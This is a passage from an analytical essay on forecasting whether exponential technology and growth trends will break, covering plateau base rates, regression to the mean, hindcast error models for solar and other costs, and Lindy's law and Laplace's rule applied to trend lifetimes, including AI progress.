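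Data can also be missing from the start of a trend. AI Impacts' series for steam power plants starts in 1920, although engineers had been improving such plants for decades by then. If trends break at a constant rate, the missing years don't bias the estimate of that rate, but they do make the trend look younger than it was when it stopped. This matters for any method that combines the rate with a trend's age.

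Eight of the eleven series track records. A record rises only when someone beats it, so it can stay flat for years while the technology behind it improves. Suppose new records arrive at random, once every four years on average. About 29% of the gaps between them will last five years or more, so a century of steady progress will contain about seven apparent plateaus. These plateaus raise the measured rate of breaks. Random timing cannot explain the longest plateaus, however, because fewer than one gap in a hundred would last 20 years.

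The data show little sign of this effect. If records were producing many false plateaus, the record series should have stopped more often than the averages, but they stopped less often. The eight record series stopped 13 times in 365 years of progress, or 3.6% a year. The other three series, which are averages for tractors, locomotives and power plants, stopped five times in 101 years, or 5.0% a year. Five stops are too few to show that averages really do stop more often.

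Other kinds of series can also advance in steps. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance jumps and then stays flat for a time. They compared it with eight other models using a total of 804 years of data on 25 technologies from six markets. Markets with more competitors had smaller steps and longer waits. A forecaster who expects a smooth curve could mistake one of these waits for a break.

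Judging plateaus by eye probably makes the 4% rate too low as an estimate of how often trends break. If growth falls from 40% to 15% a year, the trend has broken, but its line on a logarithmic chart still climbs, so the slowdown is easy to miss. Only two of the 18 plateaus are slowdowns of this kind, both in particle accelerator energy. The 4% rate is therefore closer to an estimate of how often trends stall.

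### Where the cases came from

AI Impacts was collecting examples of progress stopping, so its collection cannot show how often progress stops. Three of its series come from Sahal's 1981 book. The other eight come from a study of 38 trends that AI Impacts had done earlier to find sudden jumps in progress. AI Impacts does not explain why it chose those eight. If it chose them because they had plateaus, its sample overstates how often progress stops.

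If none of the 30 trends left out of the count ever stopped, and each had 42 years of progress (the average for the eleven it included), the true rate of stops would be only 1% a year. That is the most extreme case, and the real rate is probably higher. In the earlier study, AI Impacts judged at a glance that 15 of the 38 trends had changed their rate of progress sharply at least once. Some of those changes were speed-ups, so this is not a count of stops, but it suggests that many of the other trends had a smoother history than the eleven.

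All eleven series have at least one plateau, but this is weak evidence of selection because the series are long. With a 4% chance of a plateau each year, we would expect only about one of the eleven to have none.

A search for sudden jumps also tends to find trends with long flat stretches, because a record set far above the trend takes decades to beat. The nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and shipbuilders seem to have taken forty years to build a larger one. On a chart of the largest ship built to date, those forty years would look like a stall, even if the typical new ship kept getting bigger.

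The same problem affects superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The highest known temperature at which this happens rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 kelvin in 1986. Physicists then discovered a new family of materials and raised it to around 125 kelvin by 1988, the start of a 27-year plateau. At the average pace before 1986, that last rise of 95 kelvin would have taken more than 270 years. Someone who extended the trend in 1985 would therefore have predicted too low a temperature throughout the plateau, yet superconductors are counted as a trend that stopped.

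Selection can also make the rate of breaks look too low. Sahal and AI Impacts needed long series, and a trend that fails after three or four years seldom produces one. The rate for trends in their first few years is therefore probably higher than in these cases. The missing early failures matter less for a trend that has lasted for decades.

The data are another source of error. AI Impacts described much of the data in its earlier study as at least somewhat unreliable and said its methods involved many judgements, though it expected the broad outlines to be correct. Such errors could make the rate too high or too low.

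### Shared causes

Eight of the series were improving in 1930, and six of them had stopped or slowed by 1940. Three were improving in 1990, and none of those had stopped by 2000. If trends stopped at a constant rate of 4% a year, about a third of those still improving would be expected to stop in each decade.

AI Impacts notes that several plateaus fall in the Second World War, which changed research priorities. Four, in land speed, tractor efficiency, power-plant efficiency and light intensity, began between 1939 and 1945. The war's effect on light intensity was mixed, because a wartime weapons programme produced the argon flash that set the record. The plateaus of the 1930s began too early for the war to have started them. The Depression is a plausible cause of some, but AI Impacts does not examine this possibility.

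The 1973 oil shock also affected several trends at once, including US electricity demand and, through it, nuclear power. But it cannot have caused any of the plateaus in AI Impacts' count, because none began between 1971 and 1975. Sahal's three series had all ended by 1970.

Shared causes don't change the estimated rate, but they make it less certain. If the 18 stops were independent, the 95% interval for the rate would be 2.3% to 6.1% a year. If they contain only as much information as nine independent stops, the interval widens to 1.8% to 7.3%, and the chance that a trend stops within five years could be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

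A forecaster who thinks another world war is unlikely could exclude 1939 to 1945, which lowers the rate to 3.2%. But Kahneman and Tversky found that experts left risks such as war out of their forecasts without saying so, and excluding those years would repeat that omission in the base rate.

### When countries grow fast

National economies provide a larger sample of fast exponential growth. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) asked whether China and India would keep growing as fast as most forecasters assumed. They divided each country's record of income per head into episodes, separated at the years when its growth rate changed most clearly. They ignored small changes and required each episode to last at least eight years.

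They found 28 episodes in which growth exceeded 6% a year, about two standard deviations above the average for all countries. The median episode lasted nine years. Seven were still running when the data ended. Of the other 21, only two gave way to faster growth, in South Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991. The median growth rate in the episodes that followed was 2.1%, close to the world average. In 14 of the 19 slowdowns, growth fell to less than half its earlier rate, enough to count as a break.

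Lowering the threshold to 4% made little difference. Pritchett and Summers found 70 episodes of growth above that rate, again with a median length of nine years, and only four ended in an acceleration. Some slowdowns became long stalls. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years, which Pritchett and Summers say no one was predicting in 1980.

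The median of nine years is less informative than it looks, because the method requires every episode to last at least eight. The 28 fastest episodes lasted 313 years in total, and in 224 of those years the method could not register an ending. Dividing the 14 breaks by 313 years gives 4.5% a year, which is close to the rate for technologies but does not confirm it. The method also sets the dates of each episode in hindsight, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between the boom and what followed.

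Pritchett and Summers ran another test that avoids both problems. They calculated growth over fixed decades for every country with enough data (up to 142) and measured how well each decade's growth predicted the next. The correlation between neighbouring decades was between 0.24 and 0.36. A country that grew one percentage point faster than another in one decade grew only 0.2 to 0.4 points faster in the next. The link almost disappeared for growth rates three decades apart, such as those of the 1970s and the 2000s.

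To turn these figures into a forecast, suppose the world average is 2% a year and a country keeps 30% of its lead over that average. If it has been growing by 8%, the best guess for the next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8%. This has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's adjustment for the editor's book forecast. By this formula, any country growing faster than 7% a year should slow to less than half its current rate. A country growing by 3% should slow only to 2.3%.

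Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A country's growth in any decade reflects both lasting strengths and temporary luck, and the fastest-growing countries have usually had more than their share of luck. Pritchett and Summers argue that growth will slow mainly because rapid growth tends to slow. They compare this to the supposed curse of appearing on the cover of *Time* magazine. People reach the cover when their careers are going unusually well, so a setback often follows.

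Extrapolation works well for a country whose growth rate is already near the average. Pritchett and Summers projected Denmark's income per head forward from 1916 at its earlier growth rate of 1.9% a year, and the result for 2010 was within 1.3% of the actual figure. They think such successes have given economists misleading habits, because extrapolation and regression to the mean give nearly the same answer in these cases.

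For China, one of Pritchett and Summers's regressions predicted that growth per head would average 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023, compared with 9.7% if the previous decade's growth had continued. The actual rate was a little under 6%, according to official figures. The regression was much closer than extrapolation, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had a better forecast. In October 2013 it predicted growth of about 6.5% a year for 2014–2018, and official growth was close to that. Pritchett and Summers had criticised the IMF's forecasts for assuming that growth persists more than it has in the past.

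The lesson applies to technology, but probably less strongly. Pritchett and Summers found that nearly all the variation in growth comes from changes within countries over time, whereas technologies seem to differ from one another more consistently. Transistor counts grew by an average of 41% a year for fifty years, and no series of bridge spans has grown nearly as fast. A fast technology trend probably keeps more than 30% of its lead over the average, but we can't work out the right fraction from data on countries.

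It is also unclear which average a technology should regress towards. Sood and colleagues found that technologies' performance clusters by market and that recent technologies improve faster than old ones. They also found that even within a single market, neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law holds for all technologies. A forecaster might therefore compare a new kind of disk drive with other recent storage devices rather than with bridges or tractors.

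Some slowing is still likely whenever people notice a trend because it is fast. Someone who took an interest in DNA sequencing around 2010, when costs were plunging, would have extrapolated from a few unusually good years. Pritchett and Summers put the burden of proof on anyone who expects rapid growth to last, while Vaintrob would give the continuing trend some weight by default. The choice between them depends partly on why the forecaster noticed the trend. If someone was tracking it before it became fast, its speed is less likely to be due to luck.

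### Which trends belong in the class?

Hard disk density can be described as a technology trend, an information technology trend, one that depended on shrinking a component, or, by 2020, one in an industry with only three manufacturers. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and each class could have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One response is that every probability is relative to a class, so a rate of 2% in one class does not contradict 5% in another, but a forecaster still has to decide which rate to act on.

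The table gives the rate for several classes. Some classes combine AI Impacts' series with cases from earlier sections, so their rates mix plateaus with breaks and are only rough.

| Class | Breaks or stops | Years of progress | Rate per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven AI Impacts series | 18 | 466 | 3.9% | 18% |
| Information technology: fibre optics only | 1 | 20 | 5.0% | 22% |
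| Fibre optics, clock speed, disk density, TOP500 total and transistor counts | 4 | 165 | 2.4% | 11% |
| Rising spending: accelerators, tall structures and bridges | 4 | 154 | 2.6% | 12% |
| The same three, ignoring the accelerator slowdowns | 2 | 179 | 1.1% | 5% |
| Accelerators, tall structures, bridges, fusion, TOP500 total and nuclear capacity | 8 | 210 | 3.8% | 17% |

The only information technology in the AI Impacts data is fibre-optic cable capacity, which improved for a total of 20 years and stopped once. With only one stop, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.1% to 28% a year, which is too wide to be useful. Adding four computing trends lowers the rate to 2.4%, mainly because transistor counts had 50 years of unbroken progress. But clock speed, disk density and the TOP500 total are among the earlier cases because they broke, and two of those breaks share a cause. The lower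 rate is therefore weak evidence on whether information technologies are less likely to stall than others.

The break rate for trends driven by rising spending depends on which trends count as spending-driven. A record bridge or accelerator is usually bigger and more expensive than the last, so both seem to count. Leaving out the accelerator slowdowns, because progress never quite stopped, cuts the rate by more than half. Adding fusion, supercomputers and nuclear capacity brings it back to nearly 4%.

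The risk of a break may also not be constant for this class, because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. Suppose spending on a technology starts at 0.01% of the economy and grows by 30% a year, while the economy grows by 3%. Spending would reach 1% of the economy after about 20 years and equal the whole economy after about 40. The risk of a break must rise at some point in between. A forecaster who knows the current share should use it, even if the historical count shows no rise in risk.

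A narrower class contains cases that resemble the trend more closely, but fewer of them. The highest rate in the table is between four and five times the lowest. The statistical uncertainty from having eleven series with shared causes is about as large, so choosing the class more carefully would not make the estimate precise.

Two people who disagree about a trend can also each find a reference class that supports their view. One cites transistor counts, the other cites aircraft speeds, and each rejects the other's comparison. Members of online forecasting forums call this "reference class tennis".

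Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed giving up the term "outside view" in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He listed the things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by intuition, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only 20% of uses involved a reference class. His main complaint was that people trust these other methods more because they share a name with reference class forecasting, which has better evidence behind it.

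Kokotajlo notes that people also apply the label "reference class forecasting" to mere analogies. He thinks a true reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance. By that standard, a class that includes tractors, superconductors and bridges is more like a set of analogies than Flyvbjerg's 172 road projects are.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected that people misuse many useful words, and that listeners can ask what a speaker means by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice very sensible but stood by his original advice. Another reader kept using both terms, "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms, without assuming that either is more reliable. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* still treats "outside view" and "reference class forecasting" as synonyms.

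Giving up the phrase would make arguments clearer, but people would still argue over which reference class to use, because anyone can pick five convenient cases and call them one. In *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that people can draw any conclusion they like from history by cherry-picking the technology. Another participant had already called the commenter's broader position, that history offers no lessons at all, "a pretty wild claim".

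Cherry-picking a comparison class is a real danger, but rejecting comparison classes for that reason would also rule out methods that work. Questions in the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock also allow many possible classes, and forecasters who used comparison classes tended to be more accurate. Those questions usually cover about a year and often concern common events such as elections, which have many past cases. With only eleven series, the choice of class affects the estimate far more. It helps to choose the class before calculating its rate, and to report the rates for other reasonable classes.

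### Following every trend from a fixed date

A better study would start from a past date, such as 1975. Researchers would search the journals, government reports and trade magazines of the time and list every technology that someone had described as improving by a steady percentage a year, along with the published growth rate. They would then follow every trend on the list for ten years and apply the same definition of a break to each, chosen before they looked at the outcomes.

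This design counts the trends that continued, which a collection of failures would leave out. It also prevents researchers from dropping a trend because its limit seems obvious now. Each trend comes with a dated publication, which makes it easier to tell whether informed people expected the break.

Data on some trends would still run out. Suppose the researchers list 60 trends and find after ten years that 15 have broken, 36 have continued and nine no longer have data. If none of those nine broke, the base rate is 25%. If all of them did, it is 40%. Leaving them out gives 29%, but that assumes they broke as often as the others. They may have broken more often, because an organisation may stop publishing a series when the figures stop improving.

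Researchers would need to repeat the exercise from several starting dates. In the AI Impacts data, six of eight series stopped or slowed in the decade after 1930, but none of three did in the decade after 1990. A study that used only one of these dates would have made trends look either very fragile or almost permanent.

People are more likely to publish a trend when it is unusually fast, so a list of published trends would include some that were about to slow simply because they had been unusually fast. This makes the list less representative of technology as a whole, but more useful for judging a trend that is itself famous for its speed, because that trend came to people's attention in the same way.

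Pritchett and Summers did something very similar for countries by comparing fixed decades. But they left out countries with less than 25 years of data. That removed all the successor states of the Soviet Union, where some of the worst economic collapses of the 1990s took place.

AI Impacts did not choose its series by following all published technology trends from a fixed date, and no study that does so seems to have become a standard reference. Hindcasts using a collection of 66 cost series come closest, but the researchers dropped 13 series and measured the size of forecast errors rather than how often trends broke.

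## What do the errors of past extrapolations say about the chance of a stall?

A forecaster can extrapolate many old trends from past dates, measure how far each forecast missed, and use the spread of the misses as the uncertainty of a new forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* Unlike counting breaks, this method doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a break or identify its cause. If a war, a shortage or a physical limit slowed one of the trends, the forecasts made beforehand were too optimistic, and their errors include the slowdown whether or not anyone foresaw it.

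### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond use the natural logarithm of cost, so that a constant percentage fall becomes a constant yearly step. Their model has three parts:

change in log cost = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, vₜ is this year's random shock, and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year. A drift of −0.10 lowers the cost by about 9.5% a year. If θ is positive, one bad year makes another more likely.

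Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, because each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost, not from a fixed trend line. If a shortage leaves a cost 30% above its old trend line, someone who fits a straight line to all the data expects the cost to return to that line. A forecaster using the random walk does not expect this return and extends the usual rate of change from today's cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. It can still be wrong in a particular case, as when solar prices returned to their old trend after the silicon shortage.

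Without any carry-over, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster repeats every year. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on five yearly changes, the first term is 20 and the second is 80. With 33 yearly changes, the second falls to 12. When the record is short, most of the uncertainty in a long forecast comes from not knowing how fast the trend really is.

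### Testing the model on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, treating every possible year in each series as the present. They estimated the drift and noise from the latest six years of costs, then forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own noise so that they could combine results for memory chips, whose prices changed wildly, and milk, whose cost hardly moved. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model implies.

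However, the mean squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The carry-over, θ, accounts for the difference. Estimates of θ from the individual series averaged about 0.25, but Farmer and Lafond needed 0.63 to match the observed errors, and their statistical tests rejected 0.25. So θ is partly a correction factor for whatever else made the forecasts miss, including breaks. It is also the only number in a forecast for one technology that comes from data on the others.

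For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the difference between predicted and actual progress could easily have been chance. At longer horizons, progress was somewhat slower than predicted. This is evidence that the forecasts were biased towards optimism, but it comes from much less data. Only nine of the series are long enough for a forecast 20 years ahead, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that distance are for the cost of milk in the United States. Milk also accounts for about a fifth of all 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change their results qualitatively.

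### The solar forecast

A solar module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15, and they set θ at 0.63. The log of the price should fall by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7 by 2030, giving a median forecast of $0.15. The forecast error over 17 years has a standard deviation of 1.03. For the 2030 price to be at or above the 2013 price, the error would have to be at least 1.7, or about 1.65 standard deviations, and the chance of that is about 5%.

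Without the carry-over, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the chance of a stall 1.3%, so the 5% figure depends heavily on a correction estimated from other technologies. That figure may also be slightly low because of the bias at long horizons. If solar's true drift were −0.09, for example, the chance would be 7%.

Farmer and Lafond's formula implies the chance of a slowdown, though they do not state it. The chance that the price will still be above $0.35 in 2030, which would mean a rate of decline below half the trend rate, is about 21%. Over the first five years, the chance of no fall is about 14%, and the chance of a rate of decline below half the trend rate is about 30%.

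These chances are high because solar prices are noisy compared with their drift, partly because of the price plateau in the 2000s. Transistor prices in the same collection have a drift of −0.50 and noise of 0.24, so the chance that they fall at less than half the trend rate over five years is only about 5%. For memory chips, which improved almost as fast but much less smoothly, the chance is about 17%.

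*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of solar modules in 2023 at about $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. The median forecast for that year was $0.30. The forecast succeeded, but the test was easy because the 95% range for 2023 ran from about $0.07 to $1.26, so the price could have risen by half from its 2013 level and still been inside it. To return to its 2013 level by 2030, the price would have to rise about 3.5-fold.

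### Why the chance of no progress falls with time

The table compares the solar forecast with a constant 4% yearly chance of stopping, the rate from AI Impacts' plateaus.

| Years ahead | Solar model: no price fall | Solar model: less than half the trend rate | Trend has stopped, at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 37% | 4% |
| 5 | 14% | 30% | 18% |
| 10 | 8% | 25% | 34% |
| 17 | 5% | 21% | 50% |

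In the solar model, the chance of no progress falls over longer periods because the drift is constant. The expected fall in log price grows in proportion to time, from 0.1 after one year to 1.7 after 17. Accumulated shocks grow more slowly, so they become less likely to cancel the expected fall. In a single year, an ordinary shock is larger than the drift, which explains the 26% in the first row.

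In this model, a slowdown is either a run of bad luck or a sign that the forecaster overestimated the drift. After a run of bad luck, the old rate should return, as it does after a pause. The model doesn't allow for a technology that reaches a limit and stays there. Under a hazard rate, by contrast, the trend could break in any year, so the chance that it has broken can only rise over time.

The columns also measure different things. A trend that stops in year 16 counts as stopped in the last column, although its average progress over 17 years is almost unaffected. If a trend stops for good, its average falls below half the old rate only when the stop comes in the first half of the period. If the chance of a stop is 4% a year, the chance of such an early stop is 10% over five years and 29% over 17. The solar model gives a 30% chance of falling below half the old rate over five years and 21%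 over 17. For a trend as noisy as solar, ordinary fluctuations are therefore the greater risk over a few years, and lasting breaks are the greater risk over longer periods.

Farmer and Lafond have some evidence that drifts are stable. When they estimated the drift from up to 16 yearly changes instead of four or five, the errors shrank about as much as they should if the drift is constant. If trends often changed speed, older data would have been less useful. But the comparison could only include technologies with long enough records, and fewer than a third of them had enough data to go beyond 16.

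### Trends missing from the test

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 cost series and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, Brazilian ethanol and gas-fired power plants, because they showed no statistically significant improvement over their full length. Dropping them is the main weakness of the test, because a forecaster partway through a series could not have known how the rest would turn out. A trend that improved for years and then reversed could fail the significance test, which would exclude its forecast errors.

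Suppose a cost falls by 10% a year for eight years and then rises by 5% a year for twelve. A forecaster extrapolating the trend in year 8 would expect the cost to fall by another 72% by year 20, but it would rise by 80%. The forecast would be too low by a factor of more than six. Farmer and Lafond would have dropped this series because it fails their test for improvement, so their results would have left out this very large error.

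Not all 13 series would have produced errors like this. Nuclear costs in the data rose by about 14% a year on average, so extrapolation would probably have predicted further increases. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, so extrapolation might have done better than the experts. Nobody would have expected crude oil to follow an exponential decline either. Only the series that looked like good trends at first matter here, and the published averages do not show how many of the 13 did.

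Farmer and Lafond checked their results by repeatedly discarding about half of the technologies at random, and the pattern of error growth stayed the same. However, they drew these samples from the 53 technologies that had passed the test, so we can't tell from this check how including the other 13 would have changed the results.

To estimate roughly how much the omission could matter, suppose that a fifth of apparently sound trends are like the missing series, and that half of those make no progress over 17 years. If the solar model's 5% holds for the other four-fifths, the overall chance of no progress is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. This is probably too high for solar, which by 2013 already had 33 years of price data showing a clear decline. A fairer hindcast would apply the significance test at each starting date, using only the data available by then.

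The choice of technologies is also narrow. Of the 53 series, 39 are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those series end before the 1973 oil shock, which raised raw material costs for many chemicals, so their errors reflect earlier unforeseen events but not that shock.

### Building breaks into the forecast

Some statistical models explicitly allow for future breaks. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) treats a series as a succession of periods with different behaviour, separated by breaks that the forecaster cannot observe directly. The forecaster uses past breaks to estimate how long such periods last and how much changes from one to the next. The forecaster then averages over possible futures with no further breaks, one break or several, and assumes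 that behaviour after each new break comes from the same distribution as in past periods.

When Pesaran and his colleagues applied the method to interest rates on US Treasury bills, it gave better forecasts than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. The method is harder to apply to technology data because a series of 15 or 20 yearly costs may contain one break or none, which is too few to estimate how often breaks happen. The forecaster would have to estimate that frequency from other technologies, and would face the same problem of choosing a reference class.

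Suppose we remove the carry-over of shocks from the solar example and instead give the drift a 4% chance each year of dropping to zero for good. The typical error after 17 years stays about the same. But the chance of no price fall by 2030 rises from 5% to about 11%, because these breaks can only slow progress, while shocks can also speed it up. The chance of no price fall over five years is about 12%, so the chance no longer falls much over longer periods.

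The size of past errors therefore can't show whether carry-over or lasting breaks caused them. Their direction gives a little more information. Lasting breaks would make long forecasts too optimistic, as Farmer and Lafond found for forecasts more than 11 years ahead, but starting from unusually good years would have the same effect.

### Later tests

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the hindcasts on 51 of the same technologies, using cumulative production as well as time. They assumed that each technology's learning rate stays constant (Wright's law). These forecasts were only slightly better than simple extrapolation, even though they used the true future production, which a real forecaster would not know. The two methods give similar results because cumulative production usually grows exponentially too.

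They would diverge if production slowed. In Lafond's data, each doubling of cumulative solar production lowered module prices by 23%, and cumulative production grew by about 37% a year. If that growth fell to 17%, prices would fall by about 6% a year instead of 11%, close to the threshold for a break, even if each doubling still lowered them by 23%. Simple extrapolation would not predict this. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at their current growth rates, solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so the growth has to slow before then.

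Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably has a strong sample bias, because they took the series from published examples of experience curves. The best value for the carry-over also depended on how much data they used and how far ahead they forecast, which they took as a sign that the model was incomplete or that the trends were not fully stable.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for this. This test also used actual deployment instead of a forecast of it.

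Way and colleagues also examined 2,905 projections from the large models that inform climate policy. The projected declines in solar system costs between 2010 and 2020 averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Like the forecasts of solar installations described earlier, these projections were wrong because they included too much slowing, and extrapolation would have been far more accurate.

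But solar is a favourable case. Way and colleagues chose technologies with strong records of improvement, and note that the costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant after inflation. They describe improvement rates as remarkably consistent within the group that does improve. Some of that consistency may come from the selection, since a technology that stops improving early is less likely to be in the group. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) lists biased data selection and models that fit past data too closely among the common faults of technology forecasts. Farmer is a co-author of all these later studies, so they are not fully independent checks of his method.

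Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) come closest to using data to predict a break in a trend. They forecast the parts of each technology's cost separately. For solar, the cost of modules and the other costs of building a plant have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

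Suppose turbines and other costs each make up half the price of a wind farm, and turbine costs fall 4% a year while other costs stay flat. The total initially falls by 2% a year. As turbines become a smaller share of the total, the decline slows, and after 27 years it is only 1% a year. The trend has then reached the threshold for a break without a shock or a change in either part's rate of decline. A forecaster who extrapolated only the total would have seen little sign of this in the early years.

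## What does a trend's age say about how long it will last?

Lindy's law needs only a trend's age, whereas Farmer and Lafond's method needs years of data on the trend and on others like it. Under Lindy's law, we should expect something of unknown lifetime to last about as long again as it already has. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it in 1982 from an anecdote about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen.

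Under the most common form of the law, a trend of age T has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more years. A ten-year-old trend therefore has a 67% chance of lasting at least five more years, a 50% chance of lasting at least ten and a 10% chance of lasting at least ninety.

### Two ways to derive the law

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the first derivation in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). He assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its lifetime, so the fraction of its lifetime already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is T years old lasts at least t more years if that fraction is at most T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t).

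Gott first used the argument on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life. That would give the wall between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

The second derivation doesn't need a random moment. Suppose a trend has a constant hazard rate h, and the forecaster considers every value of h from 0 up to some maximum K equally likely:

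1. If the rate were known, the chance of surviving T years would be e^(−hT).
2. Averaging this over all the possible rates gives (1 − e^(−KT))/(KT), which is close to 1/(KT) when KT is large.
3. In the same way, the chance of surviving T + t years is close to 1/(K(T + t)).
4. Dividing the second chance by the first gives T/(T + t) for a trend that has already survived T years.

In this model, a trend's hazard rate stays the same as the trend ages, but each year without a break is evidence that the rate is low. After T years, a forecaster's average estimate of the rate is 1/T, which is 14% a year for a trend that has lasted seven years and 5% for one that has lasted twenty.

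Under this formula the median remaining life is T. The median is more useful than the mean, which is infinite because very long lives are not rare enough to keep it finite. If we count only the years up to some limit, the mean depends heavily on that limit. For a seven-year-old trend, it is 19 further years if we count only the next hundred years, 35 for the next thousand, and 83 for the next million.

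### Alexander's calculation

In his Astral Codex Ten post of May 2026, Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI progress as a default for people who don't trust any model of what drives it. He dated the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. Under that law, its chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, so its chance of ending in that time is 2/9, or 22%. Its chance of ending within five years is 5/12, or 42%.

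Alexander wrote that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is right only if "average" means the median. Mandelbrot's original version of Lindy's law was about the mean. Ord shows that if the mean remaining life always equals the age, a trend that has lasted T years has a (T/(T + t))² chance of lasting t more. Under that version, the seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of 2.9 years. The two versions are incompatible, so anyone who uses the law has to choose one.

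Alexander's figure assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far longer than the rest, and he said he didn't know what this meant in the case of AI. One interpretation, from the second derivation, is that each trend has a constant chance of breaking every year and the forecaster has almost no idea what that chance is.

### What Gott's tests show

Gott usually gave a 95% range for how much longer something would last, from 1/39 of its age to 39 times its age. On the day his paper appeared, 313 heads of state and government were in power. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that the range was right for 295 of the 312 whose outcomes were known, or 95%. But the top of each range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so for a seven-year-old trend it runs from about two months to 273 years.

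The physicist Carlton Caves says that the random-moment argument works only if we don't know the thing's age. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he describes a test with 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. In 1999 he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before reaching twice their 1999 age.

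Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his rule should work for a dog chosen at random. He is right about the group as a whole, since about half of any mixed group of dogs will be in the first half of their lives. But if we know that a particular dog is twelve, we can't conclude from that proportion that it has an even chance of reaching 24.

Ord's distinction between calibration and accuracy explains how both men can be right. Suppose that in each year of every person's life, we estimate that they will live as many more years as they have already lived. Half of the estimates will be too high and half too low, so they are well calibrated. They are also very inaccurate, because they are usually too low for young people and too high for old people.

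Caves shows that once we know something's age, the forecast depends entirely on the distribution of lifetimes we expected beforehand. Gott's rule follows only if the chance of a given lifetime falls with the square of its length, so that a life of 10 to 20 years is twice as likely as one of 20 to 40. Caves accepts this assumption for things with no identifiable time scale. Gott replies that there may well be a time scale, but he doesn't know it. For technology trends, we have at least a rough idea of the time scale because we can count how often earlier trends broke down.

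### Laplace's rule

Lindy's law is closely related to the much older rule of succession. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. If every possible daily chance of failure was equally likely at the start, the chance that the sun fails to rise after N successful days is 1/(N + 2). For a trend that has lasted seven years, the rule gives a 1/9, or 11%, chance of a break in the next year, 20% within two years and 38% within five.

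These figures are slightly lower than Alexander's because they are calculated in whole years. Counting in months raises the two-year figure to 22%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates how the choice of time unit changes the estimate, using two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another decade without earthquakes, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%.

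Sevilla and Erdil fix this by dividing time ever more finely until the answer converges, which gives T/(T + t) again. If S events have happened during a fixed period of T years, they put the chance of no events in the next t years at (T/(T + t)) raised to the power S + 1. They warn that the rule performs badly when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

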